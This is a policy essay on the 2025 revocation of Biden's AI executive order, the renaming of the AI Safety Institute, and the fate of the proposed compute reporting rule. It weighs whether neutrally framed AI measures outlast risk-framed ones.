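# US federal AI safety reversals in 2025 and whether neutral measures outlast risk-framed ones

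## What was ordered in 2023, what was cancelled in 2025, and what counts as survival

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about artificial intelligence. One instruction required the Department of Commerce to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government on how they trained, protected and tested them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body that tested AI models, but the institute stayed open.

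These events suggest that measures politicians present as protection against danger may fall with the government that made them, while measures that offer testing, measurement, standards or shared computing may carry on. Any count of survivors must first account for two complications. A new president can cancel some measures far more easily than others, whatever their wording, and a body can keep its offices after it has lost its purpose.

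### Orders, rules and statutes

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for Congress, explains that lawyers widely accept the power as part of the office. An order has legal force only where the president draws on authority that the Constitution or Congress has given him. It remains in force after he leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. A successor can revoke it alone, immediately and for any reason, unless Congress has codified it, meaning written it into a statute.

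Richards gives an example from outside technology. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. All three acted within about a month of taking over the White House from the other party. Obama's order lasted through Trump's first term and was still in force when Richards wrote in March 2021. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" an order then in force. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on powers it delegated, though the president can veto the attempt. Congress can also refuse to pay the salaries of an office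 that an order created.

An agency rule, or regulation, is harder to remove. An agency writes it under authority from Congress, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires the agency to publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, publish a final text and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Because the act defines rulemaking to include repeal, a new administration that wants to remove a finished rule must go through the same steps again, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Courts have mostly held that even suspending a rule's effective date requires the full procedure, according to the Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Congress can overturn recent rules through a faster vote under the Congressional Review Act, which then bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule.

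Two kinds of agency work lack this protection. A new president can freeze a rule that an agency has proposed but not finished, and recent presidents who took over from the other party have all done so in their first days. An agency can also generally withdraw guidance, which explains how it reads the law or what it intends to do, without following any procedure. The voluntary guidelines and benchmarks that Biden requested in 2023 have similarly weak protection, so their legal form cannot explain why some of them lasted.

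A statute is an act of Congress, and only a later act can change it, so a president cannot change the statutory definition of AI on his own. Biden in 2023 and Trump in 2025 both took their definitions of AI from *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, which contains the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order covers only communications and documents that are not statutes, and that for now it gives the new phrase the old statutory meaning.

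### The events of 2023 to 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. The AI Safety Institute followed in November as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

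The text of the revocation gives little support for reading it as a verdict on AI safety. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) is a list of revoked orders and memoranda, 78 in total by Trump's later count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). The AI order appears in the list between one about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs of Executive Order 14148, Trump criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Biden's AI order also covered much more than danger. One of its eight principles concerned equity and civil rights, and it cited with approval an order on racial equity that Trump revoked in the same list. Someone could have wanted the AI order gone without holding any view about the risks of AI.

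Three days later, Trump gave a reason specific to AI when he described the revoked policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", a complaint about burdens on industry. He also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias", which, like the burdens on industry, is a separate issue from whether the systems are dangerous.

### The review clause

Revoking an order cancels its instructions but does not by itself erase the guidelines, memoranda and other work that agencies produced while it was in force. Some older law can also outlast the order. Biden's 2023 order amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In March 2025, Trump told the Speaker of the House that this emergency remained in effect, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

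In section 5 of Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to immediately review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions that agencies had taken under the 2023 order. They had to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new order's policy, set out in section 2, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind each of those actions, or propose to do so. Where they could not finish at once, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump also gave the White House budget director 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

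The words "or may be" cast the net wide. The phrase "consistent with applicable law" drew it in again, because a finished rule would still need its notice and comment period. (Executive Order 14148 had already set up a parallel review, by the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, with no standard beyond "as appropriate".)

Under the clause, reviewers had to ask whether a measure fitted a policy of American dominance, regardless of whether it mentioned danger. A measurement program could fail that test if it slowed companies down, and a safety program could pass if it helped against foreign hackers. Neutral wording might still have helped a measure pass, since a reviewer in a hurry may well judge by titles, but that effect would come from the reviewers' habits rather than from the clause.

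### Three kinds of measure

The idea of a bridging measure comes from a dispute among researchers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) examined the split between scholars who stress the near-term harms of AI and those who stress its long-term effects. They borrowed from legal theory the term "incompletely theorized agreement", which describes people agreeing on a particular policy without agreeing on why it is right. A bridging measure is a policy that people with different views of AI risk can each support for their own reasons. Stix and Maas were writing about cooperation between academic camps, so claims that such agreements also hold between political parties, or last from one president to the next, need separate evidence.

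Government testing of AI models for hacking ability is a clear example. Someone who fears that AI may escape human control wants the test as an early warning, while someone who finds that fear fanciful may want it because foreign intelligence services can use the same models. In 2023 Biden asked NIST for ways to evaluate harmful capabilities in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and Lutnick gave the renamed center similar work in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

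A measure is risk-framed if its name or stated purpose refers to reducing danger from AI. The 2023 reporting duty is a clear example. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) places it under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI" and applies it to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human control through deception.

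A neutral capacity measure, by contrast, is meant to give government or researchers skills, data, tests or standards that are useful whatever one thinks of AI risk. NIST's general AI program is an example. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page first posted that June and last revised in September 2026, describes the program as research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. Either party could have written the page, apart from the new vocabulary in its title.

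"Bridging" describes who supports a measure, while the other two terms describe how its makers present it, so a risk-framed measure can also be a bridging one. A measure's presentation can also be mixed. Biden's order defines a testbed in purely technical terms, as a facility for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing, but places the testbeds under a heading about safety and security. It also directs the Department of Energy to build its own testing tools "solely for the purposes of guarding against" nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats.

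The AI Safety Institute is hard to classify. Its name was risk-framed, but its work was largely measurement. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it set out to assess AI risks, publish benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium. The institute outlived the change of president, which counts against the claim that neutral measures outlast risk-framed ones if it is classified by its name, and for the claim if it is classified by its work. A third reading is that it lasted because officials moved it from the risk-framed class to the neutral one in June 2025. With so few cases, this one choice can decide the result. A fair test would classify each measure by how its makers presented it before anyone knew its fate, and would treat the institute as mixed, because calling it neutral on the grounds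 that it survived would make the claim true by definition.

### Four tests of survival

"Survived" is ambiguous in a similar way. Four questions pull its meanings apart:

1. Does the measure or body still exist, in law or on the organization chart, under whatever name?
2. Does it have money and staff?
3. Does it still do its original task, with the access to AI models that the task requires?
4. Are its results public, and can it reach them independently of the officials and companies they might embarrass?

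A measure that passes the first test has survived formally. To survive functionally, it must also pass the other three, or enough of them that the original task still gets done properly.

Whether the testing center survived depends on the measure. In November 2026 it still existed, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It still evaluated advanced models and had a part in the administration's plans for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. But the Associated Press also found that it had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said its staff now informally reported to the White House. Later that month, however, the center asked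 for public comment on a draft about evaluation methods in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such a draft is useful to other testers but does not tell the public how any particular model performed.

Formal and functional survival can differ, partly because openly ending a measure takes more effort than withholding the money or staff it needs. If Congress forbids an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, the rule stays in effect, but its practical status becomes "less clear", in the Congressional Research Service's phrase. A president who wants to avoid a fight over abolishing an office can leave its top post empty. Renaming takes almost no effort and may or may not come with a real change of task.

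A task can also return after the measure that created it is gone. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order Trump had revoked, with the emphasis moved from "safety" to "security". Participation is voluntary, and the service warns of gaps if major developers decline. Judgments about survival therefore need a date, since a 2025 entry that counted Biden's order as simply dead would have needed revising a year later.

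### The question, and a sample of one

The question is whether, among the federal AI measures in place on 20 January 2025, those that officials had presented as neutral capacity later passed more of the four tests than risk-framed measures of similar legal form. Legal form matters because a duty based on an executive order and a program based on a statute have different odds of surviving under any new president. People who draft policy want to answer a stronger question, whether the *same* measure would have lasted longer under a different description. The record cannot show that directly, because we cannot observe what would have happened if a measure had been described differently.

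The record is also very short. There has been only one change of administration since these measures began, from a Democrat to a Republican, and that Republican was Trump. The dozens of measures are not independent observations, because Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda with one signature, and the same few advisers reviewed what agencies had done under the AI order. Those advisers' shared preferences, the politics of early 2025 and lobbying by the companies concerned could each produce a pattern that looks like an effect of wording. The episode also doesn't show what a Democratic president would do with a center devoted to "innovation" and "super intelligence". A single case can refute a sweeping claim, such as that every risk-framed measure ends or that every neutral one survives, but it cannot establish a survival rate for either kind.

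## The argument that neutral measures last longer, and its rivals

People who draft policy in one administration have reason to worry about the next, and the case for neutral wording is advice to them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A new president cancels what looks like the opponent's project.
2. Whether a measure looks like the opponent's project depends partly on how its makers present it.
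3. A measure that is useful to people who reject the case for AI risk keeps some defenders after power changes hands.
4. A neutral capacity measure should therefore outlast a risk-framed one, if the two are otherwise alike.

History supports the first premise as a tendency. Presidents of the two parties kept reversing each other's policy on the notice about union membership until Trump, in his first term, left Obama's version in place. A new president has limited time and leaves in place many measures he might dislike.

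The second premise concerns appearances, and a 1988 health law suggests how much they can matter. Congress had added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, and charged the richest beneficiaries an extra $800 toward the cost. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a study of why reforms take root or fail, recounts how opponents falsely claimed that every beneficiary would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer people, who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. But the damaging description came from the law's opponents, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a program by naming it well. Whatever name the drafters choose, opponents can still describe the program as they like, for example by calling a standards office a censor.

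The argument depends most on its third premise. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that institutions do not sustain themselves. People who benefit from an arrangement may want it to continue, but ensuring this "requires the ongoing mobilization of political support". A measure that could be useful to people who dismiss AI risk will therefore survive only if some of them know it exists, want it for their own purposes, have influence with the new government and speak up in time.

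The premises also describe two ways a measure can survive. It can escape attack because nobody in the new government sees it as hostile, or it can be attacked and then saved by people who want to keep it. Wording matters in the first case and usefulness in the second. A program with a bland title and no users has only the first kind of protection, while a test for AI-assisted hacking may have the second even if its title is alarming. If survival depends on usefulness, renaming a program will do little to protect it, and drafters would do better to find users for it in the other party.

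### Agreement without a shared theory

The third premise comes from legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes can settle cases without resolving their philosophical disagreements, by agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considered such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

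Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People can write a constitution by agreeing on abstractions, but they need agreement on particulars to live under it. In AI policy, "America should lead in AI" and "AI should be safe" are abstract formulas, while "the government should measure whether this model can help someone write malicious software" describes a practice. A bridging measure needs agreement on a practice, because two officials who both favor "standards and innovation" may want opposite things from an office with that name.

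Stix and Maas recommended such agreements for AI policy where a dispute looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is caution in publishing AI research that others could misuse. A scholar worried about criminals and disinformation and another worried about the open development of far more advanced systems can both support that norm. Stix and Maas also listed a "longer shelf-life" for policies as a benefit, meaning that a rule better withstands technical change if it neither assumes that AI will advance nor becomes obsolete when it does. They warned that political moods might shift and make progress harder, which they treated as a reason to act soon.

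This idea is harder to apply to a change of government, because the agreements Sunstein studied hold among people who took part in them. The judges on a panel each accept the result, but an incoming president was not part of the bargain and replaces many of the officials who made it. His own people must find new reasons to continue the same practice. They may well find them for hacking tests, but they are much less likely to for a measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe they do not believe in.

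Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. Such agreements can be brittle, because the parties never explored where their agreement ends. They are also a stopgap, and parties who settle too soon may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The agreements can also shrink to a vague principle, such as a call for "responsible AI development", which stops people from arguing about fundamentals but doesn't give them a policy.

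### Four rival explanations

Suppose that neutral AI measures do turn out to last longer. The cause might still be something that tends to accompany neutral wording.

Legal form is the simplest rival explanation, since an order is easier to cancel than a statute, whatever its wording. But later officeholders can also repeal a statute, underfund it or pass a new policy that makes it ineffective, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out. Elaine Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's earlier book on the fate of reforms, gives the example of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed tax breaks that benefited a few people to pay for lower rates for many. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 further changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform.

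A second explanation is the burden a measure imposes. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, summarizes political scientist Paul Pierson's influential account of why governments find social programs hard to cut. A cut imposes concentrated losses on beneficiaries in return for small gains spread across everyone else. Repealing a duty on AI companies instead gives a few firms an immediate gain, while the public loses a protection that few people knew they had. The 1988 Medicare law fits this explanation as well as the one about appearances. Kamarck attributes the revolt to wealthy beneficiaries who objected to paying for coverage they already had, and when Congress created a new drug benefit in 2003, it made participation voluntary. The charge may have hurt the 1988 law as much as the false claims about it did.

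Burden and framing are hard to separate. Governments usually justify requirements on companies by citing a harm they want to prevent, so compulsory AI measures will tend to be risk-framed. If companies lobby successfully against compulsory measures, a new government will reverse risk-framed measures more often than neutral ones, even if nobody in it cares about the framing.

The third rival explanation is that a measure's survival depends on who benefits and whether they are organized. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms destroy an existing policy subsystem, roughly the settled network of agencies and interests around an issue, and reshape the politics that follow. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set an end date for the federal board that had shielded them from competition, which left opponents of the reform with no agency to go back to. In contrast,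 the Model Cities program of the 1960s did not last. Its planners wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding, and each place received so little that no constituency had much reason to defend the program. A few years later the government folded it into another funding stream.

Hacker adds that policies last longer when they benefit sizable organized groups, lead to large organizations that are expensive to set up, or involve long commitments around which people plan their lives. A computing program could meet the last condition if researchers built multi-year projects on it. But such dependence takes time, and the measures in Biden's AI order had less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it.

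The last rival explanation is that a measure's survival depends on how closely it is tied to the president who made it. The nearest research concerns statutes. Patashnik and Zelizer think a law is probably at greater risk if it passed over the near-unanimous objection of the other party, although they concede that systematic data are lacking. They quote the political scientist David Mayhew, who observed that a party that loses a vote and stays angry has an incentive to keep fighting. An executive order involves no vote, so the other party never shares responsibility for it. On this explanation, a president's signature initiative is more vulnerable than a program that predates him, even if the initiative is described blandly and the program has an alarming purpose.

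The table applies the original argument and its four rivals to three measures that an outgoing president might leave behind without the protection of a statute: a reporting requirement for AI developers, an office that tests models with the developers' consent, and a program that gives researchers time on powerful computers.

| What decides survival | Compulsory report | Voluntary testing office | Shared computing |
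|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Falls if its stated purpose is to prevent danger; lasts longer as an industrial survey | At risk as a "safety" office, safer as a "standards" office | Lasts |
| Legal form | Ends when the successor revokes the order behind it | Exposed, because its department can close it | Exposed, because its agency can stop funding it |
| Burden | Falls, because developers gain from repeal | Lasts while developers can decline | Lasts, because it imposes no duty on companies |
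| Organized beneficiaries | Falls, because each citizen gains too little to fight for it | Lasts only if developers or other agencies want the tests | Lasts if researchers already depend on it |
| Tie to the president | Falls if it was part of a signature policy | At risk if he founded it, safer if it is older | At risk if he claimed it as his own, safer if both parties had a hand in it |

All five arguments predict the cancellation of a risk-framed compulsory report like the one Biden ordered, so its cancellation gives no reason to prefer the argument for neutral wording to the other four. The testing office is more informative because the arguments predict different outcomes for it. It would be likely to survive if burden is what matters, vulnerable if legal form is, and dependent on its name if presentation is.

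Comparing a burdensome measure in neutral wording with a light one framed around risk would be even more informative. If a new president scrapped a compulsory survey of data centers that officials justified purely as economic statistics, but kept a voluntary program openly devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, burden would look like a better explanation than wording. Few real AI measures combine these features, which is one reason to look at statistical studies of other orders, agencies and programs.

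### Measures that constrain nobody and have few defenders

Even if neutral measures last, a skeptic could deny that this is good news, because companies have no reason to lobby against a guideline they are free to ignore. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without facing the consequences of real reform. A neutral AI program could do the same for the executive branch. If so, drafters who soften a measure to help it survive give up the effect they wanted it to have.

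The reply is that a government cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until somebody has worked out how to measure them, and it can use the measurements for other decisions in the meantime. Weak agencies also sometimes become strong. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on work by Robert Lieberman, describe the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress deliberately made weak when it created the agency in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, courts read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

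That precedent should not encourage AI testers too much, because the commission had a statute for courts to interpret and the support of a mass movement. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also had support from courts and advocacy groups when it tried to combat residential segregation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but Patashnik and Zelizer report that its lack of bureaucratic autonomy left it more exposed to a backlash. A small testing office under a cabinet secretary also has little autonomy.

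Neutral measures may also lack passionate defenders. People who fear a catastrophe will testify, donate and call their representatives, but hardly anyone does that for measurement science. Model Cities, for example, had broad but mild support and did not survive.

Passionate advocates, however, help a measure only if the new government listens to them. Those close to the losing party may even confirm the suspicion that the measure belongs to that party. A neutral measure may get help from people who don't care about it much. Mahoney and Thelen call people "opportunists" if they have no settled wish to keep or destroy an institution and find it easier to use what is there than to campaign for change. By not acting, they help the institution's supporters in practice. A program may also gain defenders among the people it pays. For shared computing, the obvious candidates are the companies that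 supply the machines.

But indifference protects a measure only if ending it takes effort. If a single signature can end it, one hostile adviser can outweigh any number of people who would have left it alone. Relying on indifference therefore makes more sense for a program written into statute than for a clause in an executive order, so the advice about wording depends partly on the measure's legal form.

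### Drift and conversion

The most troubling objection is that a new government can leave a neutral measure standing and change what it does. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines two ways this happens. In drift, people hold a policy in place while circumstances change around it. The federal minimum wage does not rise with inflation, for example, so those who want it lower can block new legislation and let its real value fall. In conversion, people redirect a policy to purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that the phrase also covered union organizing.

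A testing office is vulnerable to both drift and conversion. It drifts if its budget and methods stay the same while AI models grow more capable and more expensive to examine, even if no one sets out to weaken it. Its superiors convert it if they reassign its staff from searching for dangerous capabilities to promoting domestic products.

Scholars disagree about when to expect each outcome. Mahoney and Thelen, like Hacker, base their predictions on how hard it is for challengers to change the rules formally and how much discretion the people applying them have. Where formal change is easy and discretion is wide, Mahoney and Thelen predict conversion, whereas Hacker predicts formal revision or elimination. A voluntary testing office that a department created on its own authority falls into this category, so they disagree about the kind of body that matters most here. However, Hacker also gives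 a reason to expect conversion: people who can easily achieve their aims through an existing policy may leave it alone, even when replacing it would be easy. The outcome probably depends on whether the new government has any use for testers.

Neutral wording makes conversion easier. Hacker argues that a policy is easier to convert when it lacks clear overarching rules or aims. A vague purpose also helps a measure get past a suspicious reviewer. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux labor laws to strengthen weak trade unions. Mahoney and Thelen relate that employers exploited ambiguities in the text to promote forms of representation inside individual firms, which competed with the unions and weakened them further. The political scientist Chris Howell traced those ambiguities to the mixed coalition that had passed the laws. A bridging measure has a mixed coalition by design,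 so the French case suggests that it may gain formal survival at the expense of functional survival.

Drafters can limit the danger by pairing a vague title with a specific task. Stix and Maas recommend tying agreements to concrete outputs, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. If an office must run particular tests on particular kinds of model and publish the results, its next superior has less room to redirect it. But a precise duty also gives a hostile reviewer something definite to object to.

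Conversion can also widen a measure's support. German unions opposed the country's system of in-firm training when it began in the late nineteenth century. As more of their members earned qualifications through it, the unions wanted to maintain and control the system, and Mahoney and Thelen report that this made it sturdier. Security officials who would never have founded an AI safety institute might similarly come to rely on its testers. The institute's original task would then survive to the extent that it overlapped with what those officials wanted.

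### Keeping skilled staff in place until a crisis

Even a diminished office may be worth keeping because its staff know how to test frontier models. Few people have this skill, and a government that lets them go cannot rehire them at short notice. Demand for their skills can return quickly. Trump requested pre-release access only seventeen months after he revoked Biden's order. Stix and Maas observe that sudden shocks have played a key role in AI policy, and that in a new emergency, using existing, second-best tools often works better than waiting for purpose-built ones.

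The employment commission is the closest precedent among the cases here, since officials already in their posts seized chances that Congress had not planned for. But their success came from years of litigation, not from a sudden emergency. The case for waiting also assumes that staff are willing to stay, keep up with the technology and retain access to the models, and that in an emergency the president will turn to them instead of creating a new body. Drift undermines most of these conditions, and testers who have not examined a current model for two years are much less useful than they appear on an organization chart.

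Crises can end programs as well as revive them. Congress created the Civilian Conservation Corps in 1933 to employ jobless young people, on a short-term basis and without a solid institutional home. When the Second World War drew those young people into the army and the factories, politicians saw no further need for the program. Patashnik and Zelizer foresaw that once markets recovered, opponents of the financial regulations that followed the 2008 crash could similarly argue that the danger had passed. An agency that exists only to meet an emergency is open to that argument whenever conditions are calm. A body with routine work, such as developing measurement standards, has a reason to exist between emergencies, whatever it is called.

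## The reporting requirement and what replaced it

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so that the government would know about them before release. Trump ended that requirement in January 2025, and in June 2026 he asked developers for something similar. Ending the requirement fits all five explanations above. The 2026 request is better evidence for choosing between them, because Trump kept some features of Biden's scheme and dropped others.

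### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. Under the text in the Federal Register, these companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around it;
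- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model);
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, and it gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a release.

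Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Biden left the exact thresholds to the Secretary but set interim ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A model with 20 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would cross that lower threshold after about 830 billion units of training data. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

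A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to complete the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so it would take about a month in practice. Officials would therefore have known where someone could produce a reportable model within weeks, even if no developer had announced a plan to do so. In late 2023, a cluster of that size needed roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on their speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

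In Section 4.2, Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations that would require American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. He relied on emergency economic powers for this part and on a different law for the duties on developers and cluster owners.

### A defense law from 1950

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. One is the power to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", for example to study what the country's industrial base can do. Barack Obama delegated this power to the Department of Commerce in a 2012 order, and the department passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The bureau uses it to survey defense suppliers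 about their employees, finances, production and supply chains.

In 2024 the bureau had to explain why such a law should apply to chatbot developers. Its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024) begins with the makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, who already used AI and would need the strongest models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether it should "stimulate development" of more. It also had to know whether the models were reliable, since a failure in military equipment could kill people, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. The bureau turned last to the danger that adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and even there it asked what the defense industry would need in order to respond.

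Critics found the legal basis strained. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed out that concerns about "societal harms" such as discrimination and lost jobs had driven Biden's order, yet section 4.2 took its authority from a Cold War defense law. The criticism applies more to the order as a whole than to section 4.2, where nearly every item concerns security. But it partly applies to section 4.2 too, because Biden's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "discriminatory outputs".

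### The rule that the bureau never finished

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at Stanford University. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the answers were meant to give officials information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects, including safety testing.

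A single survey of a fast-moving industry soon goes out of date, so the bureau proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024. A company would have to notify the bureau by email every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large enough computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

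The bureau also raised the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, which would have let a company avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites. It left biological models to a separate survey. The six-month look-ahead clarified when companies had to report. Biden had extended the duty to planned training, but his interim threshold described a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could have argued that it did not have to report until training was finished.

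Public comment on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before Trump took office. The bureau issued export rules on chips and model weights in Biden's last weeks, but it never finalized this one, so the rule never took effect. It would have added section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but on 20 July 2026 the relevant part still ended at section 702.6. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, the Trump administration's list of regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, does not include it among the Commerce actions. This is only weak evidence that officials did not withdraw the proposal, since they could have done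 so without listing it there.

More than ten months passed between Biden's order and the proposed reporting rule. That delay made the measure easier to drop, because Trump's officials could ignore a proposal but could not have ignored a finished rule.

The bureau kept its general power to survey industry after the change of president. The code still requires companies to comply with surveys and sets out the consequences if they do not. In 2025 the bureau moved to extend the survey program it had intended to use for AI developers. It estimated 28,000 respondents and 11 hours per response in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, published in the Federal Register. The authority for these surveys comes from the 1950 act and Obama's order, so in principle the bureau could send AI developers another compulsory survey at any time.

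A compulsory program with a neutral name therefore survived, while its application to AI did not. This is some evidence that neutral wording helps, but the program may also have survived because it is decades old, has a statute behind it and spreads its demands across thousands of companies, few of which would lobby against a form that takes 11 hours to complete.

### How much the duty had produced by January 2025

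A standard approximation gives the computing power behind a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much arithmetic to correct its parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter. The bureau specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, a company could have counted the pair as one and trained a model twice as large before reporting it.

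Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was one of the largest in the world when it was released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

Seven months later, in February 2025, xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train it, about twelve times the figure for Llama and more than four times the threshold. This is an outsider's estimate, since developers rarely publish such numbers. xAI released the model within weeks of the revocation, so it must have done most of the training while Biden's order was in force.

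These figures fit the bureau's own assessment in September 2024, which said that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. By January 2025, the duty had produced one round of survey answers and no quarterly reports under the proposed rule. Few if any of the answers can have described a finished model above the threshold, but they may have been valuable because the survey also went to companies that were only planning such models. The answers are confidential by law, and the number of companies that replied is not public.

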